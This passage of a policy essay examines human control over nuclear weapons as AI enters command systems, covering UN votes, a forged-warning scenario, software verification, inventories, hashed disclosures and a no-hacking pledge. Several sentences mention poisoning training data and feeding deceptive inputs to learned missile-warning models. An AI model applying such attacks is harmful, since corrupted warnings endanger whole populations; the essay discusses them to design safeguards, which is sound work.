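However, Japan abstained and Switzerland voted in favour despite having similar complaints, so the missing benefits don't fully explain a vote against. Mennesson and Harjani reasonably infer that the nuclear-armed states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. In the same statement, the three governments repeated their commitment to human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, so they apparently objected less to the principle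 than to other states writing it down.

Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves. China abstained, but they describe its reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan objected that the text left out risks from AI beyond NC3 and ignored differences in how states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them. Pakistan was right about the first point, since the resolution would not cover a targeting program such as Maven. Mennesson and Harjani give no reasons for India, Israel or North Korea.

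The United States objected more broadly to a companion resolution on military AI in general, which it said could lead to a "global governance regime". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against the companion resolution. Britain and France did not, which suggests they were willing to discuss military AI at the UN but did not want this particular text on nuclear weapons.

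### What happened in 2026

The companion resolution led to an informal exchange of views in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first meeting under UN auspices on AI in the military domain, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which five of the nuclear-armed states belong, had ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

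The nuclear resolution had put its subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, but there were no prominent reports of a successor by early December. On 19 October, India's representative told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This was a change, because Indian envoys had previously avoided discussing AI and nuclear weapons together. India may have given up little by making this promise, since *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published in April by the Indian research institute ORF, judged that India was unlikely to automate its nuclear command soon because politicians keep firm control of the weapons.

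On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase the risks. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, which bans nuclear weapons for its members, and all nine boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

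Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the conference had nevertheless influenced them, citing a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law. Both deal with the damage from past tests, which a government can address without revealing anything about its command systems, so they are weak evidence that the same pressure will work on AI.

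### A forged warning under each commitment

A hypothetical case shows why the wording matters. Suppose an intruder corrupts the software that combines sensor data, causing a false warning. The president believes the warning and orders a launch, and the crews confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out.

| Commitment | What people must control | Would this launch break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No, because a person decided |
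| Section 1638, 2024 | Execution of the president's decision, alongside technical safeguards | Probably not, because people carried out a genuine order |
| American, British and French commitment, repeated in 2025 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Perhaps not, if an officer had reviewed the false picture |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Arguably, because an intruder controlled part of the system |

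The third commitment is much stronger than the first two because the word "informing" extends it to the people who handle warnings and intelligence. But a government could satisfy it with an officer who reads a corrupted screen and has no separate data to check it against.

### Why software is hard to verify

Arms inspectors can count missile silos in satellite photographs, and a government can't easily hide a new one. But software has no visible size or location, and its owner can copy it in seconds and replace it as soon as the inspectors leave.

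If two rivals agreed to keep machine-learning models out of their launch systems, inspectors would have to find every computer in each system, examine its programs and make sure nobody changed them later.

Detecting later changes is the easiest part. A standard formula can turn any file into a short string of characters, called a hash, which will almost certainly be different if even one character of the file changes. Inspectors could record the hash and check it again on their next visit, though they would have to trust that the file they were shown was the one the computer runs.

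Letting inspectors examine the programs is more dangerous for the owner, because an inspector who obtained a copy could search it for flaws, and models such as Mythos have made that search much easier. If the program is a learned model, even an inspector with full access may not be able to tell what it will do with an unusual input.

A government can show inspectors a system in which an officer decides, but the hardest part of verification is proving that it has no second, automated one. The Soviet Perimeter system stayed secret for years, although it included missiles that American intelligence tracked in flight.

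Human control is even harder to inspect than software, because it depends on what people do. Two command centres could use identical programs, but officers in one might have ten minutes to decide and a separate radar feed, while officers in the other might have to press "confirm" within five seconds. Inspectors could watch an exercise, but only one that their hosts had chosen.

A physical barrier would be easier to verify. If a launch circuit stays open until somebody turns a key, an inspector can examine the switch and its wiring without reading any code. The inspection would be fairly good evidence that a person controls the last step in that system, but it would not show whether the warning that led someone to turn the key was sound.

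ORF reports that non-nuclear states see this difficulty as a danger in itself, because states feel less secure when they can't verify how far their rivals have integrated AI. Some measures could still reduce the danger without requiring states to open their command systems to foreigners.

### Secret inventories and inspectors with clearance

The United States already requires its civilian agencies to list the AI they use. It could also require a classified inventory of the AI in NC3 and share it with the responsible members of Congress. For each machine-learning model, the inventory would list the model's function, its supplier, the source of its training data and its results on tests with deceptive inputs.

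Congress could add questions about AI to an existing assessment instead of creating a new channel. Section 492 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires senior officials to assess the safety, security and reliability of nuclear delivery systems and the nuclear command system in every even-numbered year.

Legislators who received the inventory could not discuss it in public, but they could refuse to fund a system that worried them. They would need staff who understood the inventory. Spies would want it, so it should not be on a network that many people can access.

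An inventory also depends on the honesty and knowledge of the people who fill it in. A contractor may have added a learned model in an upgrade without telling the command. A team of independent specialists with security clearances could check a random sample of systems. If N systems include h with an undeclared model, and the team examines n of them, its chance of finding at least one is:

chance of finding one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ʰ

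American NC3 has about 200 systems. If five contained an undeclared model, a team that examined a random sample of 40 would have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one system contained a model, the chance would be 20 per cent, but a new random sample each year would raise it to 67 per cent over five years. These figures assume that the list of systems is complete and that the team recognises any learned model in the systems it examines.

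Such a team could also attack the models, as DARPA's SABER team is meant to do with battlefield AI. It should report to someone other than the commander whose systems it tests, or it may come under pressure to soften its findings.

These measures suit countries whose legislators can challenge the government. They would achieve little in North Korea, and probably not much in China or Russia. They also don't reassure rivals, who don't see the inventory or the test results.

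### Publishing categories of use

Governments would have to disclose some information about their use of AI to reassure rivals. They could agree on a short list of tasks, such as maintenance, network defence, intelligence analysis, missile warning and the transmission of orders, and state publicly whether they use machine-learning models for each, without naming products, suppliers or sites.

The usual objection to disclosure is that it helps attackers. If a state confirmed that it uses AI in missile warning, an enemy would learn that data poisoning and deceptive inputs were worth trying. Confirming that it doesn't would reveal much less.

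Because of this difference, states without learned models in missile warning would have little reason not to say so, and rivals would then assume that any state that stayed silent was using them. A government that expected this might refuse to take part from the start. Pakistan's complaint about differences in disclosure suggests a similar worry, since a state with a small arsenal may think that uncertainty protects it.

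Cryptography offers a partial solution. A government could write down its full list of answers, add a long random number and publish only the hash of the two together. Without the random number, a rival could quickly work out the list by hashing every possibility, because 20 yes-or-no answers allow only about a million different lists. If a crisis arose years later, the government could privately show its rival the list and the number, and the rival could confirm that the list was the original one.

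Because of the hash, a government that wanted to deceive would have to choose its lie years in advance, before it knew which lie would be useful. The hash would still not prove that the list was true when the government wrote it.

### A pledge not to hack nuclear command

The most direct measure against hacking would be an agreement between nuclear-armed states not to break into each other's NC3. It would not require any of them to reveal what AI they use. It would also reduce the danger Acton describes, that a victim of spying will think an attack is coming.

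A government trying to verify its rival's promise can't inspect the rival's hacking units, but it can search its own networks for intruders. Finding one would give it some evidence of a violation, though it might blame the wrong country, as American officials did in 1998. Finding none wouldn't prove that the rival had kept its promise, because the intruders might be well hidden.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as NC3. Most American command systems serve conventional forces too, and the Pentagon would not want to give Russia a list of the ones that matter most for nuclear war. Without a list, each side could claim that it had mistaken a nuclear network for a conventional one. As a compromise, the parties could protect functions instead of named sites by banning any interference with missile warning or the transmission of nuclear orders.

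AI makes it harder to draft a pledge against cyberattacks on nuclear systems. A pledge against "intrusion" would not cover an attacker who put poisoned images into a public dataset that a rival's developers later downloaded, so it would also have to prohibit corrupting the data, models and suppliers of nuclear systems. It could not sensibly prohibit every deceptive input, because that would include the decoys and camouflage that states use to protect their mobile missiles.

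Spying would be the hardest thing to give up, because of what it can reveal in a crisis. A government that broke the pledge by keeping a hidden connection to its rival's command network would run a greater risk than before, because a rival that discovered the connection would know that the government had broken an explicit promise. A pledge against sabotage alone would be easier to sign, but it would not remove the danger that Acton describes.
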